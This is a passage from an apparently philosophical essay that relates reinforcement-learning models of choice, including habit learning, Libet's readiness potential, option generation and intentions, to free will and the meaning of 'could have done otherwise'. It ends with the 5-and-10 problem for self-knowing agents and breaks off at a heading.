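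Collins tested this assumption by looking at people's mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns from disappointing outcomes should avoid the wrong key they have already tried, so their mistakes should tend to involve the other one. People showed this tendency when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, people late in learning were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one.

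The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit of the kind that Miller and colleagues described, which ignores whether the answer was right. In simplified form, the habit for pressing key a on seeing picture s changes like this after each press:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1 − H(s, a) ]

This update resembles the one for a stored value, except that it uses 1 in place of the reward, whatever the outcome. Making a mistake therefore strengthens the habit of making it. The same kind of model also outperformed the alternatives in a data set of 34 people where the feedback was sometimes misleading, a setting that should favour gradual learning from reward.

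A habit like this cannot learn a good policy alone, because it does not register rewards, but it can copy one. Suppose memory of recent rewards controls half of the machine's turns at the fork and makes it go left, the better direction, on 80% of them. Habit controls the other half and makes it go left as often as it has done lately. If the habit starts at 50%, the machine turns left 65% of the time overall. Once the habit has caught up with 65%, the machine turns left 72.5% of the time, and this continues until the habit also reaches 80%.

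Collins simulated a similar arrangement with two options that gave rewards unreliably. The habit alone did no better than chance. When working memory supplied half of the policy, the habit's own policy came to resemble a value learner's.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mice that could train such a habit. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. At the rear of the striatum, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when a mouse moved towards the other side, and the size of the reward made no significant difference. The response shrank as the mouse practised and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse was making a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation.

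This is how an action prediction error should behave. This error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its past behaviour predicted that action, like the term in square brackets in the habit equation. When the researchers artificially triggered the dopamine at the moment of choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. The stimulation did not affect the current choice. It also does not seem to have worked as a reward, because the mice did not seek out places where they received it.

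The mice still needed to learn from reward. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only the repetition signal never mastered the task, one with only reward prediction errors did, and one with both learned fastest. The experiments suggest that control passes from the reward-based system to the repetition-based one. Silencing neurons in this part of the striatum made no significant difference early in training, but it disrupted choices more and more once a mouse was choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. A well-practised choice may therefore involve no comparison of values when it is made, even though earlier comparisons made it habitual. However, the same region also responds to threats, and other laboratories think its dopamine signals errors in predicting danger.

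Ben-Artzi and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that people do learn values automatically. Their participants chose between coloured leaves, and only the colour affected the chance of a reward. Each leaf appeared on a random side of the screen, and everyone passed a quiz showing that they understood this. When both colours differed from those on the previous trial, the 504 people in the first experiment chose the same side again 47–48% of the time after a reward and 43–44% after no reward. This difference did not fade over three days of practice in a second group, and people who showed it more strongly earned less.

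A habit that is insensitive to outcomes cannot explain this result, because the reward made the difference. But the effect is small, and Collins could have missed a process that weak. Adding reinforcement learning as a third process made the fit worse in Collins's data, but the larger model could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so Collins does not rule out this third process. Other researchers still treat the slow process in this task as reinforcement learning, as *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* does.

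### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A model can predict choices fairly well and still be wrong about how people make them. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues collected choices from 862 people who repeatedly picked one of four options worth between 1 and 100 points, with the values drifting over 150 trials. The best standard reinforcement-learning model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 25% for guessing. A flexible neural network predicted 68.3%, so the standard model was missing a systematic pattern in the choices.

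The researchers replaced parts of the standard model with small neural networks to find out what it was missing. Letting the rule for updating values take any form barely helped, at 60.8%. Letting each update depend on the values of the other options raised the figure to 65.4%. The model reached 68.3% only when they gave it a separate memory of past rewards and actions. One number per option seems to retain too little of the past. This doesn't rule out that people assign values to options. The successful model still did, but it calculated each value from the latest reward and its memory instead of adjusting the old value.

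In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise short programs to predict the choices of humans, rats, flies and monkeys. The best-fitting programs predicted choices better than the standard models in every data set, but by one common measure they were also about 13 times as complex, which made them hard to learn anything from. In a second stage, the system simplified the programs while keeping most of their accuracy.

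In the simpler programs for a four-option human task, the latest reward could overwrite the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. The researchers found this by removing parts of the programs, which had at first seemed to correct values gradually, as the standard theory says. If people update values this way, a high reward on the last trial should make them stay with an option, but high rewards before that should make them switch, because those earlier rewards now count only towards the alternatives. The researchers found this counterintuitive pattern in the data. A confirmed prediction of this kind is better evidence for a mechanism than a good fit, although the evidence still comes from behaviour alone.

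The same difficulty arises whenever someone infers a policy from behaviour. Anyone who watches the fork machine long enough can see that it turns left 80% of the time. An observer who assumes a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2 will calculate that the value of left is about 0.28 higher than that of right. The calculation would give the same answer if the turns came from habit and the machine stored no values. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to change the rewards, study the machine's mistakes, or look inside it.

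Therefore, even if a model of policy selection predicts what people do, this doesn't show that they choose by comparing expected results. The evidence suggests that they sometimes do, particularly when a task is new or requires several steps, and that many everyday choices rely on a mixture of recent memory and repetition.

### Libet and the readiness potential

Experiments on the timing of decisions raise a different doubt, that the brain may have decided before the person knows. In Benjamin Libet's main experiment, people watched a fast clock, flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, and noted when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* reports that it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350–400 milliseconds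 before the conscious intention, so the intention came 150–200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet interpreted the build-up as an unconscious decision already leading to action.

More recent work puts the start of the build-up even earlier, about two seconds before the movement, but *Probing for intentions* notes that researchers still disagree about what the build-up reflects. Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed the main alternative to Libet's reading, the stochastic accumulator model. In this model, brain activity fluctuates at random, and the instruction to move at some point adds a weak push towards moving. The person moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold.

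In this model, the build-up results from how researchers calculate it. They average the brain activity recorded in the seconds before each movement. Because the activity always crosses the threshold at the end of these stretches, the average shows a steady climb. The average leaves out the many climbs that fell back without a movement. The noise in the brain also contributes to the climb because it changes smoothly, with each moment resembling the last. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) extended the model to include such noise.

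On this reading, the start of the climb is not a decision. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that the model estimates the decision happens roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of the decision. The model also correctly predicted that if people waiting to move hear an unexpected sound and have to press a button at once, their fastest responses should come when the activity was already high by chance. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that a slow build-up preceded the fast responses and began well before the sound, when nobody could have been preparing to respond to it.

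Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In the terms of the fork machine, their options had equal values, so noise had to determine the choice. A choice between options that differ in value should depend much less on noise. If the accumulator model is right, the readiness potential before such a choice should be weak or absent.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks, the choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. People took an average of 2.3 seconds when the choice mattered and 1.0 second when it did not. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52%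 of the time, about chance, when it did not.

The readiness potential appeared clearly before arbitrary choices. The average signal before deliberate choices was not significantly different from zero. The first analysis could not distinguish a weak signal from none, but a second, which measured the change from a point closer to the movement, gave moderate evidence that there was none. The result remained when the researchers compared the quicker participants' deliberate choices with the slower participants' arbitrary ones, so the difference in thinking time does not seem to explain it. Individuals varied, with 14 of the 18 showing a significant readiness potential before arbitrary choices and 5 showing one before deliberate choices.

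Libet's experiment therefore shows that brain activity can help to predict an arbitrary movement before the person reports an intention to make it. It cannot support the claim that the brain settles deliberate decisions before the person is aware of them, because the signal it relies on may not occur before such decisions. Maoz and colleagues' result does not show that conscious thought settles these decisions either. Some other brain activity might precede awareness of a deliberate choice, and a key press made after deciding does not reveal when the person first began to lean towards one of the charities.

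## What does the model leave out of deliberation?

In most experiments on planning and habit, people choose from options the researchers supply, such as two symbols, three snacks or two charities. *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* points out that everyday situations rarely come with a list of options. The mathematics of reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because a Markov decision process starts with a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function. If part of deliberating is working these out, a model of policy selection assumes some of what it should explain.

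### Where options come from

The fork machine shows how much the best policy depends on the list of actions. Going left is worth 1.0 and going right is worth 0.6, so the best policy is to go left. Now suppose the machine can push a shut door, which takes one step and always opens it. Arriving at a shut door is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 instead of nothing, and going right is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 1.08, so the best policy is to go right. More planning with the original model would not reveal this, because that model does not include pushing.

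The philosopher Chandra Sripada argued in 2016 that the ability to build options makes human freedom distinctive. He separates the constructive processes that produce options from the selective processes that weigh them and pick one. Compatibilists have written mostly about selection. But a rabbit or a honeybee also compares a few options, and it would act differently if it evaluated them differently, so selection does not explain why people are freer than rabbits. Sripada contrasts a rat choosing between two arms of a maze with a student planning her spring break. She could go to Tampa with friends, visit her family, catch up on biochemistry, earn money in the cafeteria or spend the week painting, and more ideas occur to her as she thinks.

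People can expand their options by assembling actions into long plans, imagining the distant future, inventing things, and using tools that make new actions possible. They can also think about their own desires, which gives them the option of resisting or cultivating a desire. The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with length, so an agent with ten basic actions has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty.

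What matters to Sripada is "latitude", a person's opportunities to express different things she cares about, rather than the number of options on the list, which anyone could increase with trivial variations on wiggling a finger. He pictures a space with one axis for each thing she cares about, where an option's position shows how far it advances or sets back each of them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between joining the French Resistance and staying with his mother, and these options are far apart in the space. A cancer patient choosing between two equally effective treatments with similar side effects has options that are close together. The formalism does not represent this difference, so a softmax policy gives the same probabilities in both cases if the gap in value between the two options is the same.

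If freedom depends on latitude, a yogi who cared only about meditation would have very little freedom, because only one option would express his cares. Sripada accepts this, but someone who admires wholehearted commitment might consider the yogi perfectly free. In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, Nahmias makes the less controversial point that people typically cannot choose an option they have not considered. Failures of imagination therefore limit their freedom, whatever else freedom requires.

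Defenders of the model can reply that an algorithm can generate options as well as compare them. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, describes deliberation as a search through memory. Ideas come to mind one at a time, and effortful attention controls how widely the search ranges. Suppose each search by the tea drinker has a 5% chance of turning up the idea of going for a walk instead. The probability that she thinks of it at least once in n searches is:

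1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This gives a 14% chance after three searches and 40% after ten. If she searches more widely, so that the idea has a 15% chance each time, three searches give 39%. Such a model can treat how long and how widely to think as part of the choice, and the rules of metareasoning can determine when to stop.

Hills also uses the search to explain how randomness could serve a person's will. Randomness only affects which candidates come to mind from the person's own memory, and she can reject them. There is some evidence that people control this randomness. People asked to produce random sequences of numbers produce more predictable ones if they have to do a demanding memory task at the same time. Hills thinks it matters little whether the randomness is quantum or comes from the ordinary imprecision of neurons.

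Hills is less convincing about the self. He holds that people construct their identity during deliberation by sampling their memories, and that healthy people therefore always make the choice most consistent with their identity. He intends this to answer the objection that an undetermined choice is just luck. But if deliberation produces the identity that the choice has to match, any choice would match it, so the match does not show that the choice was more than luck.

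Memory search explains how people think of familiar options better than it explains how they invent new ones. Another tool for explaining invention comes from reinforcement learning, where "option" has a different meaning, an extended action that an agent builds from smaller ones. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* gives the example of choosing to get a drink, which bundles many choices about how to move an arm. An agent that has learned such units can combine them into plans it has never carried out. A fixed set of basic movements, like a person's fixed set of muscles, is therefore not a serious limitation.

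It is harder to explain how people find the few combinations worth considering. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) suggests that people start with a goal and look for actions likely to achieve it, because working out the consequences of every action quickly becomes intractable. This narrows the search, but only once the person has a goal. Kolodny (2013) complained in *Option generation in decision-making research* that psychologists had defined option generation without saying how it works. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) still described the behavioural evidence as "scattered and inconclusive" in *Option generation in decision making*. An algorithm can certainly generate options, but it is much less clear which algorithm, if any, describes how people do it.

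### Keeping to a decision

People also decide now what to do later. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory, such a decision creates an intention, which controls later conduct and is treated as settled in further reasoning. Someone who has decided to see the dentist on Monday morning does not reconsider every hour, and she turns down other plans for that time. Intentions explain little in Sripada's valuationist model, published in 2025. On this view, people consult the values of their options at each decision, and they continue a long project because those values stay roughly the same.

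*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a case that should be difficult for Sripada's view. Someone has to do a burdensome task before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday. The longer she waits, the greater the risk that something will prevent her from doing it. People in this situation can plan to act early in the week and then do so. The paper argues that reinforcement-learning models cannot explain this, because they only select an action for the next choice point.

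Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and the effort subtracts 3, so doing it on Monday is worth 7. Waiting until Thursday brings a 20% risk of never doing it, which reduces the value to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. On Sunday evening, Monday looks better. If nothing changes overnight, an agent that compares the options again on Monday will do the task without needing an intention. But suppose the effort feels worse once it is immediate, and on Monday morning it subtracts 5. Acting now is then worth 5 and waiting is still worth 5.6, so the agent puts the task off. A person who keeps to her decision does it anyway. The case is therefore a problem for the model only if her values shift when the time comes, which is how Gold (2021) describes temptation.

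The paper rejects three explanations that a reinforcement-learning theorist might give. The simplest, based on revealed preference, is that if she did the task on Monday, it cannot have been so much worse than her other options. The same reasoning would have supported the opposite conclusion if she had waited, so it does not explain why she acted when she did. It also does not distinguish someone who was keen to start from someone who had to make herself do it. Experimenters can look for the effect of commitment by offering people the same options before and after they settle on a goal. In such experiments, people favour actions that serve the goal they have chosen, sometimes even when switching would earn them more.

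Another explanation relies on meta-control, the use of a higher-level policy to govern how one decides. On Sunday, she might see that repeated postponement is risky and adopt the rule that Monday's tasks get done on Monday. If she reconsiders the rule on Monday, following it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth 5.6, so she breaks it. If she does not reconsider it, the rule functions as an intention.

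Metareasoning gives people a reason not to reconsider a decision, because thinking again takes effort and often changes nothing. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) proposes a controller that reopens a decision only when certain signals, such as conflict or strong feeling, cross a threshold. This would explain why people leave most of their plans alone. It is less helpful with temptation, because a surge of reluctance on Monday morning might cross the threshold and reopen the decision.

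The remaining explanation uses successor representations. An agent with one of these stores M(s, s′), the discounted number of times it expects to be in state s′ after starting from state s. It then calculates values directly from the rewards:

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

By imagining Monday's task in advance, she might build such a representation and join the steps into a single chunk that runs to the end once it begins. However, the formula uses current rewards, so if the effort feels worse on Monday, R changes and the value of acting falls. The chunk could protect her from second thoughts halfway through, but only once she has started.

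A reinforcement learner can handle the case if its state includes the fact that it has made a decision. Suppose breaking a decision carries a penalty of 1. Waiting is then worth 4.6 and acting is worth 5, so the agent does the task on Monday. The formalism allows this penalty, but anyone who adds it accepts Bratman's main point, that having decided can affect what someone does in addition to the pros and cons of the task itself. The argument therefore counts more against Sripada's view than against reinforcement learning.

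The argument also covers only model-based accounts, and reinforcement learning offers other explanations. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, discusses temptation using several distinctions, including one between Pavlovian control, in which things automatically attract or repel us, and instrumental control, which depends on what actions achieve. Monday's reluctance might be a Pavlovian response, and the planned value of acting could then stay at 7 throughout. The theorist would still have to explain why planning controls the action on some Mondays and not others.

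Bratman's theory also has problems. According to *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, he holds that people stop deliberating about what to do once they form an intention, and then reason about how to do it. A model-based agent does both together, because it evaluates an end by simulating the steps towards it. People often do this too. For example, someone may decide against going to a concert after finding that there is no train home. However, the paper's evidence comes mainly from laboratory tasks in which one choice leads quickly to the next. Such tasks can show that people consider means and ends together, but they provide little evidence about decisions that people hold for days.

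*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two theories. Values guide choices from moment to moment, while a standing intention removes some options before the person evaluates them. Someone who has committed herself to a particular job may never consider a comparable one elsewhere, even if she would have valued it highly. Memory can also alter the commitment when she is not deliberating. As the details fade, "this job" may become "a job of this kind", which no longer rules out the job elsewhere. The account is still a proposal, but it shows that choosing by value is compatible with having intentions. Carruthers also accepts both, arguing that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decisions and that intentions are real and distinct from desires.

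### Is agency computable?

Some ends are hard to write as a reward function. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum objects to theories built on momentary choices between sharply defined outcomes, because many long-term ends leave partly open what would count as achieving them. Someone who sets out to write a good novel may discover what she is aiming for only as she writes.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) draw the far more radical conclusion that agency is not computational. They distinguish small worlds, where problems are well defined, from large worlds, where indefinitely many things might matter and most cues are ambiguous. The fork is a small world, but organisms live in a large one, so they have to work out what is relevant to a problem before they can solve it. They argue that no algorithm can completely capture this process,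 although they accept that a program can simulate parts of it.

They assume that algorithms exist only in small worlds. A program runs on a fixed set of symbols and rules, but its problems need not be fixed, just as the 26 letters of the alphabet don't determine which books people will write. A program can add new states to its model, combine old actions into new ones and change what it searches for. *Goals And The Structure Of Experience* (2025) describes a computational framework in which how an agent divides up the world and what it considers desirable both emerge from its goal.

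Jaeger and colleagues would say that the program's rules still precode all of this, at least implicitly. By that standard, if determinism is true, the laws of nature and an organism's starting conditions implicitly precode everything it does. Jaeger and colleagues insist that their account is compatible with known physics, so they need another way to distinguish organisms from programs.

They also argue that framing a problem leads to an infinite regress. An algorithm that treats the choice of what to consider as an optimisation problem needs a set of possibilities to search, and choosing that set is another optimisation problem. This is a good argument against the idea that agents settle every question of relevance by explicit calculation. But an agent can avoid the regress by starting with a procedure it did not choose.

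Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that swims towards food by an evolved habit, which they count as a basic form of relevance realisation. Hills describes the same behaviour with a rule that anyone could program: turn in a random direction when conditions get worse. Jaeger and colleagues object that in a machine the rule comes from a programmer, but where a rule comes from does not affect whether an algorithm can carry it out. Jaeger (2023) similarly contrasts organisms, which set their own goals, with algorithms, whose goals come from outside, but this too is a difference in origin.

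Another premise comes from cell biology. Enzymes help make a cell's components, including other enzymes, so they are both producers and products of the same system. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that algorithms can never completely capture a system organised in this circular way. Jaeger and colleagues agree, and add that the parts could not start working one at a time, since each needs the others. Mossio, Longo and Stewart disputed the claim about algorithms in 2009, when they published what they called "a computable expression" of Rosen's circular organisation. The starting problem also seems manageable, because a simulation can begin with all the parts in place, just as a new cell inherits working parts from its parent.

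Jaeger and colleagues define natural agency partly in terms of an organism's self-manufacture. A simulated cell does not physically maintain itself, so a program that simulates a cell is not an agent on that definition. This conclusion follows from the definition and would be true even if every process in the cell were computable.

Jaeger and colleagues' last main premise is that an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities in its surroundings continually change one another, so nobody can list its possibilities in advance. This is plausible, and it fits Sripada's picture of a student who keeps thinking of new plans. But a process can be computational even if nobody can predict what it will do. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, though each of those programs is an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues also compare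 their argument to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that formal systems powerful enough for arithmetic, if consistent, leave some truths unprovable. This is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorems concern what such systems can prove and do not show that any physical process is beyond computation.

The argument does show that a single Markov decision process, with its states, actions and rewards fixed from the start, could not describe a person's whole life. Such a process can still describe a choice once the person has framed it, and most of the experiments use it this way. The argument also does not rule out an algorithm that revises its own description of the problem.

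Jaeger and colleagues also accuse their opponents of mistaking the map for the territory by assuming that any process a computer can simulate is itself a computation. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, denies that computational models of physical systems involve this confusion. Michael Kirchhoff argues in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that they do, because the models are idealisations. Even if Kirchhoff is right, policy selection could accurately describe how people choose, just as equations can describe the weather without the atmosphere solving them.

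## What does "could have done otherwise" mean for an algorithm?

Once its values and seed are fixed, the fork machine can only turn left. It still computes what would happen if it turned right, and an observer might say that it could have turned right. One way to make sense of this is to treat "could" as a label that a search attaches to its options.

### Options inside a search

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, counts the comparison of predicted results as a simple kind of free will and expresses it in logical notation. McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that follows if action a happens in situation s. This function covers every action without specifying which one happens, so it describes a branching future. A further rule picks out one branch:

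Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

For example, greedy John can get $2 million by one action or $1 million by another, and he prefers more money. These facts imply that he will take the $2 million, but he has to represent both results to compare them. A deterministic process therefore uses a theory with several possible futures to arrive at the actual one.

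McCarthy's criterion concerns what happens inside the system. A noughts-and-crosses program has this simple kind of free will if it compares moves, but not if it looks up each reply in a table, even if both versions play identically. By the same standard, people who act from habit are not exercising free will.

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses a similar idea to explain why options feel open. A simple planner starts from its current state and collects the states it has a known route to. If it can drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable". Each route begins with an action, so the planner has to start by labeling its own actions reachable, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks the sense that you could do something is how this label feels from the inside. People mistake the label for a feature of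 the world, so they take determinism to mean that every action except one is impossible.

The planner cannot consider only the action it will take, because it must compare actions to determine which one that is. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, although it is physically impossible that he will. Here "could" means "could if he wanted to". The word has a different sense when it refers to chance, since "I could have a heart attack at any time" does not mean "any time I wanted to".

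However, a label can be wrong. A rockfall might block the right-hand corridor while the fork machine's model still lists turning right as an option. So whether the machine could have turned right depends on the machine and the corridor as well as on its list.

An agent can check some of its labels by trying things. *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, by the physicist Mark Hadley, describes a deterministic agent that does this and that weighs several goals when it decides, say, whether to take a second biscuit. One of the goals is independence, which the agent satisfies by responding to a challenge to do otherwise. Suppose the fork machine gets a bonus of 0.5 for defying anyone who tells it it has to turn left. After such a challenge, turning right scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and turning left scores 1.0, so a greedy machine turns right. If an agent can also challenge itself and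 remember the results, it will build a record of breaking its own patterns and will report that it can do otherwise.

This explains how a deterministic agent could come to believe that it has alternatives, and even have evidence for the belief. But a dare changes the situation, so a right-handed person who signs with her left hand after one hasn't shown that she could have done so last time, when nobody had dared her. Hadley replies that people only mean they might have acted differently on another day, in another mood or with another prompt, not with every atom in the same position. List thinks most people mean more than this.

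Hadley also proposes testing for free will with challenges. To find out whether a visitor from space is an automaton, we could dare it to approach a fire. This seems a poor test, because a visitor that carefully compared its options and sensibly ignored every dare would fail.

### "If she had chosen to"

Philosophers had a similar account of "could" long before there were computers. David Hume, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer all defended versions of the conditional analysis, as Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) recount in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*. On this compatibilist reading, which List finds too weak, "she could have" means that she would have if she had chosen to, wanted to or tried. As with Jill and the necklace, such statements can be true under determinism. The analysis also distinguishes what someone could have done from what she couldn't. The tea drinker would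 have had coffee if she had chosen it, but she would not have flown to the shop by flapping her arms, however hard she tried.

The standard counterexample to the conditional analysis is a person who is psychologically unable to choose the alternative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Danielle is incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. The analysis implies that she could have picked up the blond puppy, because she would have done so if she had wanted to. But she could not have wanted to, so it seems she could not have picked it up. The encyclopedia concludes that the analysis "failed decisively", and Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, agrees with the consensus that its simple form fails.

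The example is also a problem for the search-label account. Picking up a puppy is one of Danielle's basic actions, just as jumping is for the man on the cliff, so each of them "could, if they wanted". Yet the cases seem different, because the man would jump if there were a fire behind him and deep water below, whereas no reason would make Danielle want to touch the blond puppy. Fork machines can differ in the same way. A greedy machine turns right if the reward behind the door is large enough, but a faulty machine that replaces every score for turning right with zero turns left whatever is behind the door. The conditional analysis treats the two machines alike, because the motors of both would take them right if the selection step produced that output.

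Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* uses this kind of sensitivity to reasons to repair the analysis. He proposes that a person is able to do something if it is in her repertoire, she would do it if she intended to, and she is able to intend it. She is able to intend it if forming that intention is in her repertoire and she would form it in a range of similar situations where she had reason to. Danielle does not meet these conditions because the intention is not in her repertoire. Schlosser gives the same answer for a man too terrified of spiders to choose to pick one up, and for a woman in a coma who would eat breakfast if she chose to.

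Referring to reasons also prevents a regress. If "she could have chosen coffee" meant "she would have chosen coffee if she had chosen to choose it", we would have to ask whether she could have made that earlier choice. Schlosser ends the series with the agent's reasons, which she is supposed to respond to rather than choose.

Schlosser offers these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, because of an example from J. L. Austin. A skilled golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses could still have made it.

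Other defenders of the analysis, such as Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, treat an ability as a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Their critics reply that a sugar cube does not control whether it dissolves, and that free will requires that it be up to the agent whether she uses an ability. Schlosser grants that a general ability is not enough. Sekatskaya and Schurz add a different condition, that a free action must cohere with the agent's personality, including what she wants her own desires to be.

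Schlosser's repair works for Danielle because a specific condition prevents her from choosing the blond puppy. But it depends heavily on what counts as being "in her repertoire", which is harder to judge for someone with a strong craving than in a coma. The repair also does not satisfy an incompatibilist, who wants to know whether the tea drinker could have chosen coffee with exactly the same reasons and past. Schlosser claims only a stalemate against the strongest version of the consequence argument.

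### Predicting one's own choice

The tea drinker does not know what she will choose until she has chosen. This ignorance is unusual because, if she learned the answer in advance, she could act against it.

Suppose a deterministic machine at a fork reads a prediction of whether it will turn left or right, then turns the other way. No prediction shown to this machine can be correct. An engineer who knows how it works can still write down the correct turn, as long as the machine doesn't see it. Determinism implies that a true prediction exists, but not that anyone can tell it to the agent without making it false.

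Some agents are easier than others to predict correctly when they hear the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that if an agent acts as predicted, the predictor can control it by choosing what to announce. If a machine obeyed every prediction, whichever of "left" or "right" the predictor announced would come true. An agent therefore has some reason to control how it responds to predictions.

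Jessica Taylor, who also works on the theory of agents, uses defiance to argue that some hypotheses about an agent's actions cannot be laws from that agent's point of view. An agent that can act and test hypotheses can refute "I will take action A" by taking action B, so for that agent the hypothesis cannot hold as a law. The same applies to "I will take whatever action this formula gives", as long as the agent can calculate the formula's result before acting, because it can then do something else.

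The agent's own program is a candidate for such a formula. Taylor asks what happens if the agent supposes that it runs on a particular deterministic computer. To refute this by defiance, the agent would have to work out what the computer will do at some moment and then do otherwise. But if it simulates the computer step by step, it finishes only after the moment has passed. A faster computer could report the result in time, but the simulation would then have to include that report as a new input, as with the machine that reads predictions. The agent therefore cannot know its action early enough to contradict it. Taylor concludes that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent can know.

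The argument assumes that the agent can take action B. Taylor makes this assumption openly, because she treats agency as basic and defines physical laws in terms of what an agent could do to test them. A sceptic can reply that if an agent is never going to test the statement "I will take action A", the statement may be true and may even follow from the laws of physics. The argument shows that the agent cannot treat its own action as a fixed fact while deciding, but it does not show that the agent could act differently.

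*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* presents a similar argument as a proof by contradiction. If a subroutine always returned the choice a decision algorithm was going to make, we could build an algorithm that runs the subroutine and then chooses something else, which would make the subroutine wrong. The essay, which its author no longer endorses, concludes that "could" refers to this inability of an algorithm to know its choice in advance. But the proof only rules out a subroutine that works for every decision algorithm, and many individual algorithms can still be predictable. A greedy fork machine is easy to predict, and an algorithm could calculate its choice first and then carry it out.

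An agent's inability to predict its own choice is evidence of ignorance, not of a physically open future. The agent can't avoid this ignorance if it can only learn its choice by making it, but an observer may already know the outcome. An outcome is an option only if it also depends on the agent's deliberation. People don't know whether they will have a heart attack, but that doesn't make a heart attack an option. A student who reasons that his exam result is already determined, so he may as well go to the beach, overlooks this requirement. His result may be determined, but it depends on whether he studies, and his reasoning helps determine whether he does.

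### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that knows its own program faces a more technical difficulty. If the program is deterministic and always returns "left", that is like a fact of arithmetic. To work out what would happen if the program returned "right", the agent has to suppose something logically impossible.

In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Anything also follows from a contradiction, because we can infer "P or Q" from P, and then use not-P to infer Q. An agent that can prove it will turn left can therefore prove both "if I turn right, I get a fortune" and "if I turn right, I get nothing". Conditionals about impossible situations raise the same problem in ordinary language. Williamson notes in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that the orthodox theory makes all of them true, including both "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ" and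 "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is". Probabilities don't solve the problem, because calculating the expected result of an action with probability zero involves dividing zero by zero.

The ordinary fork machine avoids this difficulty because its model treats the action as an input and leaves out the program that selects it. Demski and Garrabrant use the 5-and-10 problem to show what can happen when an agent also reasons about itself. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays whatever amount it takes. It searches for proofs about what each action would pay. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

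One would expect the agent to take $10. But consider this statement, S:

If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0.

Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it, given enough time, and take $5. The first half of S is true because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true because the agent does not take $10, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes $5.

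The proof contains no mistake. The agent rejects $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects $10. A longer search makes the problem worse, since the agent takes $10 if its search is too short to find the proof.

The agent's rule favours $10 by default and requires a proof to take $5, but Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that a more even-handed agent can fail too. This agent accepts any valid proof that some action is best, so a badly designed proof searcher can lead it to the worse one. Looking for short proofs first helps in simple worlds, where the ordinary proof that $10 is better is short. But if the world performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the ordinary proof becomes long, while the misleading proof can stay short because it doesn't need to include that calculation.

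### Repairing the supposition

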